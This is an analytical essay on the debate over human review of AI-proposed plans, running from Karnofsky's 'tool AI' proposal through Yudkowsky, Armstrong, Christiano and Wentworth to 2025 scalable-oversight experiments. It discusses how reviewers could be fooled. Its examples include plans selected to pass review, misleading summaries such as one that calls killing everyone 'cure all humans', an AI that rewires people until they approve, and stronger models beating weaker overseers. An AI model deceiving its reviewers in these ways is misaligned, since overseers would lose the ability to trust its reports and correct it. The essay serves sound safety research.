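# Human review of AI-proposed plans as a safety measure: the 2012–2016 debate and what has been learned since

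## The 2011–2012 proposal that AI should show plans and people should approve them

In plan review, an artificial intelligence proposes a plan, a person examines it, and nobody carries it out unless that person approves. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 and 2012 that people should run very powerful AI systems this way. Critics at the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford University, replied that a person's approval would give much less protection than it seemed to.

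The Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) was a small non-profit that studied what would happen if someone built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, was its best-known researcher. As Karnofsky summarised the institute's position, an AGI would probably have a utility function, meaning a rule that scores every possible state of the world, and would reshape the world to raise the score. Most such rules leave out nearly everything people value. The institute therefore wanted to work out the theory of a safe utility function, which it called "Friendly", before anyone built an AGI.

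People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute as a charity. On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and supported the institute. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until 24 June and agreed to publish the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on the discussion site LessWrong. The proposal appeared under his second objection. Yudkowsky answered by 20 June in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, followed on 10 July, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute replied in *Tools versus agents* (2012).

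### The program Karnofsky had in mind

Karnofsky asked Tallinn on the telephone why a computer that could calculate how the world would respond to different actions shouldn't just report the results and stop there. Tallinn worried about the calculation itself. A powerful system might take over physical resources to work out or test its answer, and that damage would happen before anyone had a plan to review.

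Karnofsky did not see why calculation should be dangerous. He wrote on 12 May that computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight by running procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably, and without having to rewrite their own code. He thought prediction might improve in the same way. The next day he expressed his idea in two lines of code, one that feeds data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function and another that prints the result.

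By 18 May this had grown into a sketch of a whole planner. In mathematical notation, the program finds

*a\** = the action *a* in *A* that maximises *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*))

and then displays *a\**. Here *A* is a fixed list of all possible actions, *D* is a fixed body of data larger than any person could process, *f* is the prediction function and *U* is the utility function.

The first line builds *U* from the user's input. Karnofsky assumed only that the program could understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person can. A loop then goes through the actions in *A* one at a time. For each action, *f* uses the data to predict an outcome, and *U* turns that outcome into a number. If the number is the highest so far, the program stores the action as the best one. After the loop, the program reports the best action but does not execute it. The report appears in an interface like that of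 Google Maps and breaks the action into its component parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function needed to do something beyond the abilities of present-day people and computers. He pictured it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the same one. Tallinn later complained that it was a rug under which one could sweep every potential problem, since whatever made the system generally intelligent had to be inside it. Karnofsky answered that people often consider actions without performing them, so making a prediction need not affect the world. The two never settled the point. Karnofsky's answer is fair as far as it goes, but nobody had specified how the function would work, so claims about its side effects were hard to check either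 way.

The loop in this program is an optimiser, a process that searches many possible plans and returns one that scores high on a given criterion. The criterion in the sketch is *U*, which may differ from what the user wants, for instance if the opening line interprets the request incorrectly. Karnofsky's loop checks every possible action, which no real optimiser could do. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route planner skips most routes and uses rules of thumb to find a good one, so its answer depends partly on which answers are easy for the search to reach.

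The report is the description of the plan and its effects that the reviewer sees, and it can differ greatly from the plan itself. Armstrong expected the most efficient plan for a large goal to look like a series of small technical steps (run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, email this politician). A reviewer could hardly guess the result from those steps, and so would depend on the report.

### Google Maps, and what kind of system this is

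Karnofsky modelled the proposal on Google Maps. The user enters a starting point and a destination, and the software compares routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one on a map. It does not drive the car unless somebody manages to connect the car to it. A user who dislikes the route can insist on a particular road, or change the destination if the route leads to the wrong place, and ask again. In his email of 15 May 2011, Karnofsky applied this to an AGI whose user wants to become powerful. The user states the goal, receives instructions and tools for visualising the intermediate and final outcomes, adds constraints, and receives new instructions.

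Karnofsky was answering a worry raised in an essay about wishes, which Tallinn had pointed him to: a powerful machine might grant a request literally and wreck everything the speaker forgot to mention. Karnofsky knew the argument and thought it was a good one against a machine that brings outcomes about, but a machine that only reports seemed to him a different case. His view is understandable, because if such a machine misunderstands a request, the user sees a bad suggestion on a screen and corrects it.

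In the 2012 post Karnofsky defined tools and agents by what they do with a calculation. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given existing data *D*. An agent then executes the action. A tool AI summarises the calculation for the user without carrying out the action. The summary includes the recommended action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well. Programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this. IBM's Watson, for example, acted as an agent when it answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He added that nobody should expect a tool's summary to be deceptive, because nothing in its instructions rewards deceiving the user.

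Yudkowsky called the same thing a planning oracle. The word "oracle" belongs to a classification of Bostrom's that Tallinn passed on to Karnofsky on 25 May 2011, three years before Bostrom published it in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, gives the book's definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

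Bostrom listed tools as a further type. He also observed that a genie or a sovereign might have a preview function that describes what it is going to do before it acts. Plan review therefore does not require a tool AI, as long as a person sees a description of the plan and can still reject it.

People disagreed about whether a tool is a kind of oracle, and Karnofsky's own answer changed. In May 2011 he told Tallinn that he thought of his program as a form of oracle. A year later he distanced himself from the word, because the discussions of oracles he had seen imagined either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent whose designers had carefully given it a wish to be helpful. A tool in his sense had no wishes, so designers would not need to restrain them or get them right. Yudkowsky had written years earlier, in a passage that Grace quotes, that even a machine that only answers questions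 has to be a powerful optimiser, because it must pick good answers out of a vast space of possible ones. Karnofsky found the passage vague and replied that ordinary software already searches and scores options without acting on the result.

### Inspection and trial in place of proof

The proposal is easiest to understand next to the alternative that Karnofsky was attacking. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for the function's safety. In his scenario, someone then switches the AGI on and lets it reshape the world. Karnofsky estimated a greater than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as with an unfriendly AGI.

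He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, and Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know such a thing in advance. His reasons were more persuasive than the number. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a scheme is secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that it formalised the wrong notion of security. A machine with a sound utility function might have a flawed model of the world, and the flaw might show only after the machine had made large changes. These reasons rested on a general conviction that complex plans without feedback loops usually fail.

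Plan review was to supply the feedback. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply in 2012, Karnofsky wrote out how a developer might proceed. He used AIXI as his example, a mathematical specification of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He did not think AIXI a promising route to AGI. He chose it because it was unusually precise, and he supposed for the sake of argument that somebody had found an efficient approximation. The procedure has four steps:

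1. Write a program that computes an optimal policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and prints it in readable form. The printing follows a fixed method with no utility function behind it, and so do the tools that answer questions such as what effect the policy will have on some particular thing. The program contains no procedure for putting the policy into practice.
2. Run the program and examine the output with those tools. If the policy looks potentially destructive, adjust the program, for example by changing the utility that the policy is supposed to maximise, and repeat until the policy appears safe and desirable.
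3. Implement the policy by some means other than the AI.
4. Go on examining and implementing policies until the program has proved reliable. At that point more automation may be in order.

He argued that his approach had the advantage of letting developers rely on experiment, while the institute's had to rely on theory. In a follow-up comment he cited ordinary software as evidence. He could not understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map let him understand what the program predicted and why. Developers had repeatedly chosen to build such interfaces and improve their programs by trial, and had seldom tried to prove a program safe before running it. He thought this method was both faster and safer, because it made people less likely to put software to use before they had established that it worked. A reader in the thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection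 2* (2012) took his main point to be that tools are safer largely because they allow more feedback, whether or not they are easier to build, which seems to be the right reading.

Much of the procedure depends on the word "appears" in the second step. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed printing method could make such a policy readable at all. Adjusting a program until its output looks good also selects for looking good.

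### What he claimed for review

Karnofsky thought the safety of his program would depend on who used it. On 13 May 2011 he called it "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the machine acting on its own. Five days later he said it would be dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, but he thought it would be safe with a well-intentioned one, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks and balances. He thought research on Friendliness would not help in the dangerous case, because a greedy user would not bother with it.

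Karnofsky also did not deny that somebody could turn a tool into an agent. Tallinn's example was a trivial master program that repeatedly queries the system for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them. Karnofsky granted that such a loop would probably work, but he claimed that people would not connect one until they were very confident that it was safe. If some developers did so anyway, in a race for power, he wanted security measures to stop them.

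He also allowed for ordinary mistakes. A tool might misread a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong action first. He thought people could review less over time. A tool that needed more data would at first only recommend collecting it, and its users could drop particular steps of review once those steps had worked as intended for some time. Extending trust gradually in this way assumes that the early successes are good evidence about the later, unreviewed cases.

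Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed widely about how likely all this was to happen. On 24 June 2011 Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's position as being at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, free of side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave that combination less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his view but was close enough for the moment. He thought it more likely that specialised AI systems would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

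In 2012 he made two comparative claims, that a tool would be far safer than an agent and that inspecting plans would be safer than trusting a proof. Both could be true even if review let a disastrous plan through. His conditions for safety also concern the reviewer's character, meaning good intentions and a willingness to accept checks. The critics' two main arguments apply even to a reviewer who has both. Yudkowsky made the competence argument, that a person cannot reliably judge a plan that depends on knowledge or reasoning beyond their own. Armstrong made the selection argument, that a strong search whose plans must pass review will tend to return plans that pass, whether or not they are good.

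## Whether people can judge plans they could not have made

People would want a very powerful AI mainly for plans they could not work out themselves. The competence argument turns this into a problem for plan review. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. The plans that make such an AI worth having will depend on knowledge or reasoning that people lack.
2. A person needs that knowledge or reasoning to judge such a plan.
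3. A person who approves the plan anyway is therefore trusting the AI that proposed it.

Karnofsky wanted a person's approval to catch the AI's mistakes. If people approve a plan only because they trust the AI, their approval catches very little, and they are not much safer than if they had let the AI act without it. In 2012 Yudkowsky gave two examples rather than setting out this argument in steps, but the examples count against Karnofsky's proposal only if the steps hold.

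### The chess move and the protein

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagined someone consulting Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The machine recommends a pawn move and predicts that the player will otherwise lose. The full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position scored by a formula derived from millions of games. A strong player could follow any one branch, but the case for the move depends on all the branches together, which are too many for anyone to read.

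In the other example, a planning oracle recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A protein's effect in the body depends heavily on how its chain of amino acids folds. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not verify that the chain would fold as the oracle predicted. If the cure depends on the fold, the reviewer also has to trust the oracle's prediction that the protein will cure cancer.

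These are different obstacles. Chess players know all the rules, so a reviewer with unlimited time could check the whole tree of possible moves. With the protein, more time or more reviewers would not have helped much, because people in 2012 had no reliable way to reason from its amino acid chain to its shape.

Chess also shows that the third step needs qualifying. A player can learn to rely on a chess program by watching it win, without understanding any of its moves. This is trust, as the argument predicts, but it rests on good evidence. Karnofsky wanted developers to collect this sort of evidence by examining and implementing one policy after another until the program had proved reliable. That works well in chess because a lost game does little harm, the result is clear within hours and the next game is much like the last one. A plan to reorganise a country's economy has none of these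 advantages. So approval may well become trust, but how well founded that trust is depends on what people could observe beforehand.

### How much Yudkowsky claimed in 2012

Yudkowsky wanted to show that Karnofsky had hidden a hard problem inside one short line of code, the line that reports the best action to the user. He wrote that he was not calling any particular failure certain. In the comments he told Karnofsky that a superhuman planning oracle with thoughts people could interpret was "not unthinkable", though it "would at the least be hard" to develop. He thought such interpretability impossible only for AIXI, Karnofsky's example of an idealised agent. AIXI can represent the world in any way a computer program can, and its plans are bare motor outputs.

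His own plans also relied on human understanding. He hoped to keep parts of a Friendly AI comprehensible to its programmers by choosing algorithms whose reasons people could follow, and to slow the system down so that people could monitor it. He guessed that this might account for 30% of the total difficulty and might be where his plans failed. The effort he expected to spend on it suggests that he thought inspection had some value. He also admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

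Karnofsky and Yudkowsky differed partly over how understandable existing software was. Yudkowsky brought up the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict which films people would like. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that the people who worked on the entry had good interfaces for seeing why and had used them to improve it, but he conceded that he might need to look into the matter. Even if Karnofsky was right, a film recommender that its builders can interpret with effort doesn't tell us much about a planner that is better than its builders at everything.

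So in 2012 Yudkowsky was claiming that plans do not automatically come with readable justifications, and that for some useful plans nobody knew how to produce one. This is much weaker than the second premise, that people cannot judge a plan without the knowledge behind it.

### Finding a solution and checking it

Reviewers often don't need to redo the planner's work, though the second premise sounds right if one pictures them doing so. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses factoring as its example. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit prime numbers together, finding the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone given the right pair can confirm it in a split second by multiplying. Computer scientists study a large class of such problems, called NP, in which every correct "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning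 in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved comparably quickly, but nobody has proved it.

Yudkowsky's reply contains a good example of the same gap, although he used it to make a different point. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's cube needs at least 20 moves, and then another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in at most 20. He inferred that an oracle with better solutions than these would have to do original computer science, rather than simply run the human method of prediction on faster hardware, as Karnofsky had imagined. He may be right, but a child who knows none of this research can check a solution in a minute by making the turns and looking at the cube. So the second premise is false as a general rule.

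Following a list of turns can confirm that it solves a Rubik's cube, but not that no shorter list exists. Yudkowsky noted that people still could not compute the shortest solution for every position. Karnofsky's program was supposed to display the *best* action, and confirming that an action is best means confirming that no alternative is better. A reviewer will usually find it much easier to confirm that a plan is good than that it is the best available, but this hardly matters for safety because a good plan is enough.

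More importantly, the cube differs from most plans because turning a face affects nothing outside the cube and everyone agrees on what a solved cube looks like. Someone who has watched the last turn therefore knows everything needed to judge the plan. For nearly any other plan, a reviewer has to find out whether it works, what else it does and whether people want the result, and these questions require different kinds of checking.

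### Whether the plan works

Checking has the best prospects when a plan's goal is mathematical or physical, because a reviewer may be able to use a proof in the first case or an experiment in the second.

Even in 2012 a laboratory could have made the oracle's protein and measured its shape, for instance by passing X-rays through crystals of it. But that could take a long time, and Yudkowsky was talking about what people could verify for themselves when the oracle answered. His example is weaker now, because a reviewer could put the oracle's sequence through a program that predicts protein structures and compare the shapes. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind, was tested on structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For most of the proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

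The reviewer still wouldn't understand why the chain folds that way. They would be relying on a second program, but that is better than trusting the oracle alone, because people established the second program's track record independently of the oracle and its plan. However, a sequence unlike anything in the tests might fall outside the range where the second program is accurate. Even if the predicted shape is right, doctors would still need clinical trials to find out whether the protein cures cancer, because that also depends on the rest of the human body.

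*LLM verification* (2025) sorts tasks by how much effort it takes to check them. The low-effort tasks include checking that code passes a specific test and verifying a formalised proof, which is written so that a computer can check each step. It takes much more effort to check that code fulfils its specification, that a proof written for human readers is correct, or that a medical paper's claims hold up. In the code example, at least, the easier check covers one definite claim, while the user mostly cares about something wider.

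Experts can miss a mistake in a human-written proof for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone, and his readers had all the relevant knowledge.

Testing a plan by experiment means carrying out part of it. That is fine for a drug, which doctors can give to a few volunteers first. But a plan that would change the whole world once may have no small version that behaves like the full one, or people may have no way to tell in advance that it does.

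### What else the plan does

In 2012 Yudkowsky gave Karnofsky another example, in which two plans would get a grandmother out of a burning house but one would destroy her music collection. An AI that doesn't know music is valuable may not list that loss as an effect. It might also offer to free up large amounts of computer storage without mentioning that the plan would overwrite everyone's music. Yudkowsky added that asking for all the effects would not help, because every action has too many for the user to review.

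Part of this difficulty is about what a report leaves out, but a reviewer with an honest report would still have trouble. Write *E*(*a*) for the set of all effects of a plan *a*. To confirm that the plan works, the reviewer needs to find one thing in that set, the intended result. To confirm that it does nothing terrible, the reviewer needs

for every effect *e* in *E*(*a*), *e* is not terrible.

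A reviewer can refute the claim that a plan has no terrible effects by finding one. Confirming the claim requires checking every effect, and nobody has a complete list of effects for a plan that operates in the open world.

The history of refrigeration shows that people can misjudge a plan even when humans devised it and the reviewers understand the device very well. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons. Engineers could confirm that the refrigerators worked and that the gases would not catch fire or poison the household. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The engineers had lacked knowledge of atmospheric chemistry, which had seemed irrelevant to keeping food cold.

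People can make plans easier to judge by restricting them to kinds that have few effects apart from those on their readers, such as a list of turns for a Rubik's Cube or a printed proof. This restriction helps less when a plan has to do more in the world.

### Whether people want the result

Some judgements of this kind are easy. *LLM verification* lists "whether an image looks good" and whether a joke is funny as easy to check. In both cases the person has the result in front of them, and their reaction to it is most of what needs checking. The same is true of Karnofsky's user, who sees a bad suggestion on a screen and corrects the request.

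People are in a worse position when they have to approve a future that nobody has lived in. A proof that the plan is best doesn't settle the matter, as a discussion under John Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) illustrates with the example of buying a fridge. A shopper wants the fridge that is best by their own long-term values, which differ somewhat from both what they say they want and what they usually buy. Suppose an AI gives them a mathematical proof that one particular fridge is the best. A computer could check every step, but the proof has to start from assumptions about the shopper's values, and the shopper doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are correct.

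An experiment helps more here because people learn what they like by living with it, but it helps only if they can still change course afterwards. Otherwise they have to rely on judgement, and it's hard to see what further check could take its place.

### Plans powerful enough to matter

Yudkowsky later concentrated on the plans he thought the world would need. In September 2021 he argued with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher and the more optimistic of the two, about how hard it would be to align an AGI, that is, to get it to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thought that even in the best case, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would be able to destroy the world with it. He concluded that somebody had to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent this. His usual example was to build self-replicating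 microscopic machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which people run AI. He said he did not plan to do this and had a different, more easily aligned act in mind.

Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky saw a plausible though uncertain way forward if a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly out of human reach would immediately save the world, say because aliens had promised a safe superintelligence in return for it. People could then train a fairly shallow system on a vast number of proof patterns and let it search. He said he would be extremely interested in any pivotal act that needed only theorem-proving and did not require explaining the theorems to people, but he denied that "help us solve alignment" had much in common with this. He worried mostly about how powerful a mind each task requires and less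 about checking the result, but the task he picked was still one whose result a computer can check.

He stated the sharper claim in June 2022, in a list of reasons to expect disaster. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of the list last updated in May 2025, says there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked. It argues that an AGI searches options people do not think of, and that its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. It also argues that any pivotal act people cannot already perform must draw on facts they don't know, so they will not be competent to work out all the results.

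The Rubik's cube is not a counterexample to this, because solving one does not save the world. But the argument has a gap, because people can learn the facts a plan depends on after they first see it. The list compares the reviewer to someone in the thirteenth century who cannot tell from an air conditioner's design why the air comes out cold. That person could switch the machine on and feel the air. With a few years and a patient teacher, they could also learn the physics. They would be unable to judge the design only if they had to decide at once and could not try the machine.

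The case for Yudkowsky's claim is therefore much stronger with his timetable than without it. One defender of the claim makes nearly this point in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a recent reassessment of the list. The defender grants that people could in principle understand a design for machines that burn GPUs, but thinks it plausible that this would take months or years. Reviewers would also have to make sure that the machines target only GPUs, and not people or the AI's own off-switch. If the window is three months to two years, that may be too slow. Somebody who expects a longer window, or thinks governments could create one, has much less reason to accept the claim.

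*AGI Ruin* also sets a very demanding standard. It argues that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain, and that nobody could guarantee such understanding even with an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. This is probably true, but people also approve new vaccines and changes in tax law without fully understanding all their effects, sometimes sensibly. The example of a human trying to fool the reviewer also brings in the separate problem of plans shaped to pass review, whereas the competence argument is supposed to hold even for an honest planner.

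### Christiano's reply and Wentworth's objection

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answered within the month. He thought the claim that people could not verify such plans was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and that it fitted badly with practical experience of research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He stated most of his disagreements without argument, but gave examples when a reader asked. He said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, that physicists found it much harder to come up with quantum mechanics than to confirm that it explains what they observe, and that building a good GPU is harder than testing whether someone else has.

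These are good examples of checking whether something works. Most of them are less informative about checking for side effects, and the reviewers are mostly trained specialists looking at work by colleagues who meant to get it right.

Christiano's comparison also leaves open whether checking is easy enough for a human reviewer to do. Suppose that checking a plan takes a hundredth of the effort of finding it. If finding the plan took the equivalent of a year of human thought, a reviewer could check it in a few days. If it took the equivalent of ten thousand years, checking would take a century, which is too long for the review to be useful.

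His answer to this is aimed at the first premise. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* rejects the idea that safety requires a single pivotal act, because aligned AI systems could reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly that unaligned systems are risky. He expected early systems to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then to combine those abilities in large projects. He also thought it unclear whether AI systems would know many things that people don't. They might understand roughly as much as people do, or slightly more, or they might understand less and think much faster. If an AI system's only advantage were speed, people could still follow its plans.

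If that happens, many useful plans will be within people's competence, and the first premise will fail where it matters. This seems to me the more promising half of Christiano's case. But as another commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* points out, it is much easier to get good performance from AI on tasks where people can easily verify the solutions. Alignment research contains many tasks where they can't, so AI may contribute least to the work Christiano hoped it would speed up.

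Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is wrong about checking in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he considers things in his house such as his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator and water bottle. He expects that if he researched one at random in depth, he would usually find it was bad in some way that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the parts that buyers overlook. He expects that when people hand alignment research to an AI, the work will likewise be bad in important ways that they don't notice. He thinks there is approximately zero chance that Christiano is basically right about this, but a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work anyway.

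One reader replied that a buyer only needs a keyboard that is worth the money, not the best possible one. When this reader looked into popular products, most of the surprises were pleasant ones, clever features that no single buyer would have thought of. That is a fair answer about shopping, and a hidden flaw that makes a water bottle mediocre is far less serious than one that causes a catastrophe. But I think Wentworth's explanation holds even though his examples are weak. Checking is hard when it mostly requires knowing what to ask, and someone without the expertise doesn't know that.

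Software gives a better example, from the same discussion. A customer who outsources part of an app and receives a large chunk of code wants to know that it does what they intended and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle confirm both, but in practice, writing a precise enough specification for the tool takes at least as much work as writing the code. Another reader explained that checking can even be harder than writing, because programmers can stay within the part of the field they understand, while reviewers have to deal with whatever code they are given.

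A reviewer can always reject a plan, though. Another commenter in the discussion separates outputs that leave a reviewer unsure from those where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. Only the second kind is dangerous, because a careful reviewer rejects the first or asks for an explanation. This seems to me the best available reply to the competence argument as a claim about safety. People who know the limits of their competence and reject every plan beyond them do not have to trust the AI, but they give up every good plan they couldn't follow. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether enough good plans would remain. The reply also assumes that people who feel sure of a plan have not missed anything, yet Kempe's readers felt sure of a faulty proof.

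### Measured oversight and machine-checked proofs

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They treated it as a game between a weaker system that oversees and a stronger one that tries to get past it, and gave both sides ratings of the kind that chess players have. Under such ratings, the chance that the overseer wins is

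1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the stronger side's lead in points. Two equal players win half the time each, and a player who is 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11. What matters is the lead at the particular task, which may be larger or smaller than the lead in general ability. The researchers therefore had language models of different strengths play four games and estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability.

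They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if trusted systems oversaw somewhat stronger ones, which in turn oversaw stronger ones still. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the success rate would be 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding the liars), 10.0% in a game about catching backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates would fall further as the gap widened.

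The overseers here were language models, so the figures don't estimate how well people would do. The stronger side was also trying to win, so the results don't separate competence from deception. With those reservations, they favour a graded version of the second premise. An overseer can succeed without matching the system it judges, but its chances drop as it falls further behind, at a rate that depends heavily on the task. Even the best of the four figures is only about 50%, which is too low to rely on for a plan that could do permanent harm.

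Mathematics is the closest case to one where people can rely on work beyond their own ability. If an AI writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, specialists have to read the argument to check it, as Kempe's readers did. It can instead write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

A reviewer doesn't have to check the steps of a Lean proof by hand. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It doesn't matter how the author found the proof, how long it is or whether any human understands it. If the program accepts the proof and has no bugs, the formal statement is a theorem. Nobody has to trust the AI about that, so the second premise fails here, even for claims that may be well beyond what people could prove themselves.

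The proof-checking program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement is the one people had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A mathematician who overlooks this can misread a statement that contains a subtraction. A wrong definition can be worse. If no object can satisfy the definition, every theorem about objects of that type is true but worthless. A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions and decide whether they mean what they should. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and experts can do it well in established parts of mathematics.

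Relying on a proof is harder when the theorem is about the world. Karnofsky had pointed to encryption schemes that turn out insecure despite a proof, and a reader of Yudkowsky's 2012 reply explained how this can happen. The proof may assume a reliable source of random numbers that the real machine lacks. It may also assume that calculations take no time, when an attacker can work out the secret key by timing them. In each case the proof is valid but doesn't establish what the people relying on it needed. Yudkowsky held much the same view of his own programme. He wrote that the burden of safety lies mostly in "proving the right thing", and that most goals that look plausible at first glance would kill everyone even if somebody proved that the AI would keep them.

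## Whether the description of a plan can be trusted

Reviewers usually read and approve a report describing the AI's plan. The plan itself may be a list of ten thousand harmless-looking commands, payments and messages. Reviewers can judge the report correctly and still approve a harmful plan, much as a proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. Approval therefore protects people only if the report is accurate and covers everything they would have objected to.

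### Armstrong's argument about summaries

Armstrong developed this point in *Tools versus agents*, posted in May 2012. He imagined asking a superintelligent AI, with no objectives beyond those people give it, to prevent human suffering. He expected it to produce a long list full of ways to kill or lobotomise everyone, with perhaps no good plan anywhere. The hopeful view was that people would see just two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases, and pick the cure. Armstrong still thought the long list would be very worthwhile, because people would see that the AI had misunderstood them, adjust it and ask again. After a few rounds, a good plan might come near the top.

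Karnofsky's feedback works in that case only if the list contains the words "kill all humans", and Armstrong expected technical commands instead. The AI would have to translate those commands into a statement of their results. It could describe any plan in countless ways, so it would need a standard for choosing one. Armstrong wanted a summary to be reasonably accurate, free of irrelevant detail and not designed to seduce people into carrying out the plan. He also wanted a hypothetical human outside the universe to agree with it after seeing how the future went. He concluded that the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

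People understand these wishes easily, but a programmer has to turn them into something a computer can calculate. Suppose the AI counts a summary as good if people in the future would agree that it was good. Armstrong described plans that could then reach the top of the list. One kills everyone and another lobotomises everyone, and the AI summarises both as "cure all humans". Whether they pass depends on how the programmers define agreement. The plan that kills everyone would pass if agreement only meant that nobody objects. Another plan turns the AI into an agent that takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they agree. This standard relies on the opinions of people whom the plan has already changed, and Armstrong thought any standard based on people's reactions to a summary had the same weakness.

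The imaginary human outside the universe avoids this difficulty because no plan can affect them. But nobody can consult such a person, so the AI would have to calculate their opinion. The programmers would first have to specify human judgement precisely, which is close to the problem the Singularity Institute started with.

Programmers might instead try an "objective" definition that doesn't mention anyone's reaction, such as a list of things every summary must cover accurately. Armstrong worried about what the list would leave out, such as human autonomy and the value of social interactions with genuine equals. If the list covered only deaths, illness and income, an accurate summary could say that everyone would be healthy and rich without mentioning that machines would make all their decisions and provide all their company. A reviewer might then approve a world they would hate to live in.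 Armstrong therefore thought the standard for summaries takes the place of the Friendly utility function, since whoever writes it has to know what people value.

This goes a little too far, because a good standard for summaries is probably easier to write than a good utility function. A utility function has to specify how much autonomy is worth relative to health, while a summary only has to cover both, because the reviewer can weigh them. Karnofsky also meant users to ask about anything the summary missed. But the standard is hardest to write for losses that nobody has thought of, and reviewers won't ask about those either.

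Karnofsky expected no deception from a tool because nothing rewards it for deceiving the user, but Armstrong's examples don't require such a reward. A standard that accepts "cure all humans" as a description of killing everyone allows a false report. The selection argument depends on the separate question of whether a strong search would look for reports that persuade people.

### Choosing summaries by inspection

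Karnofsky proposed solving most design problems by trying something, looking at the result and improving it. People could apply this to summaries by having the AI write several for each plan and picking the better ones. Armstrong replied that they can't, "because we don't know what they are summaries of". To find out which summary is accurate, somebody has to compare the summaries with the plan, and anyone who could read the plan would have little need for a summary. Without that comparison, people can only pick the summary that seems clearest or most plausible.

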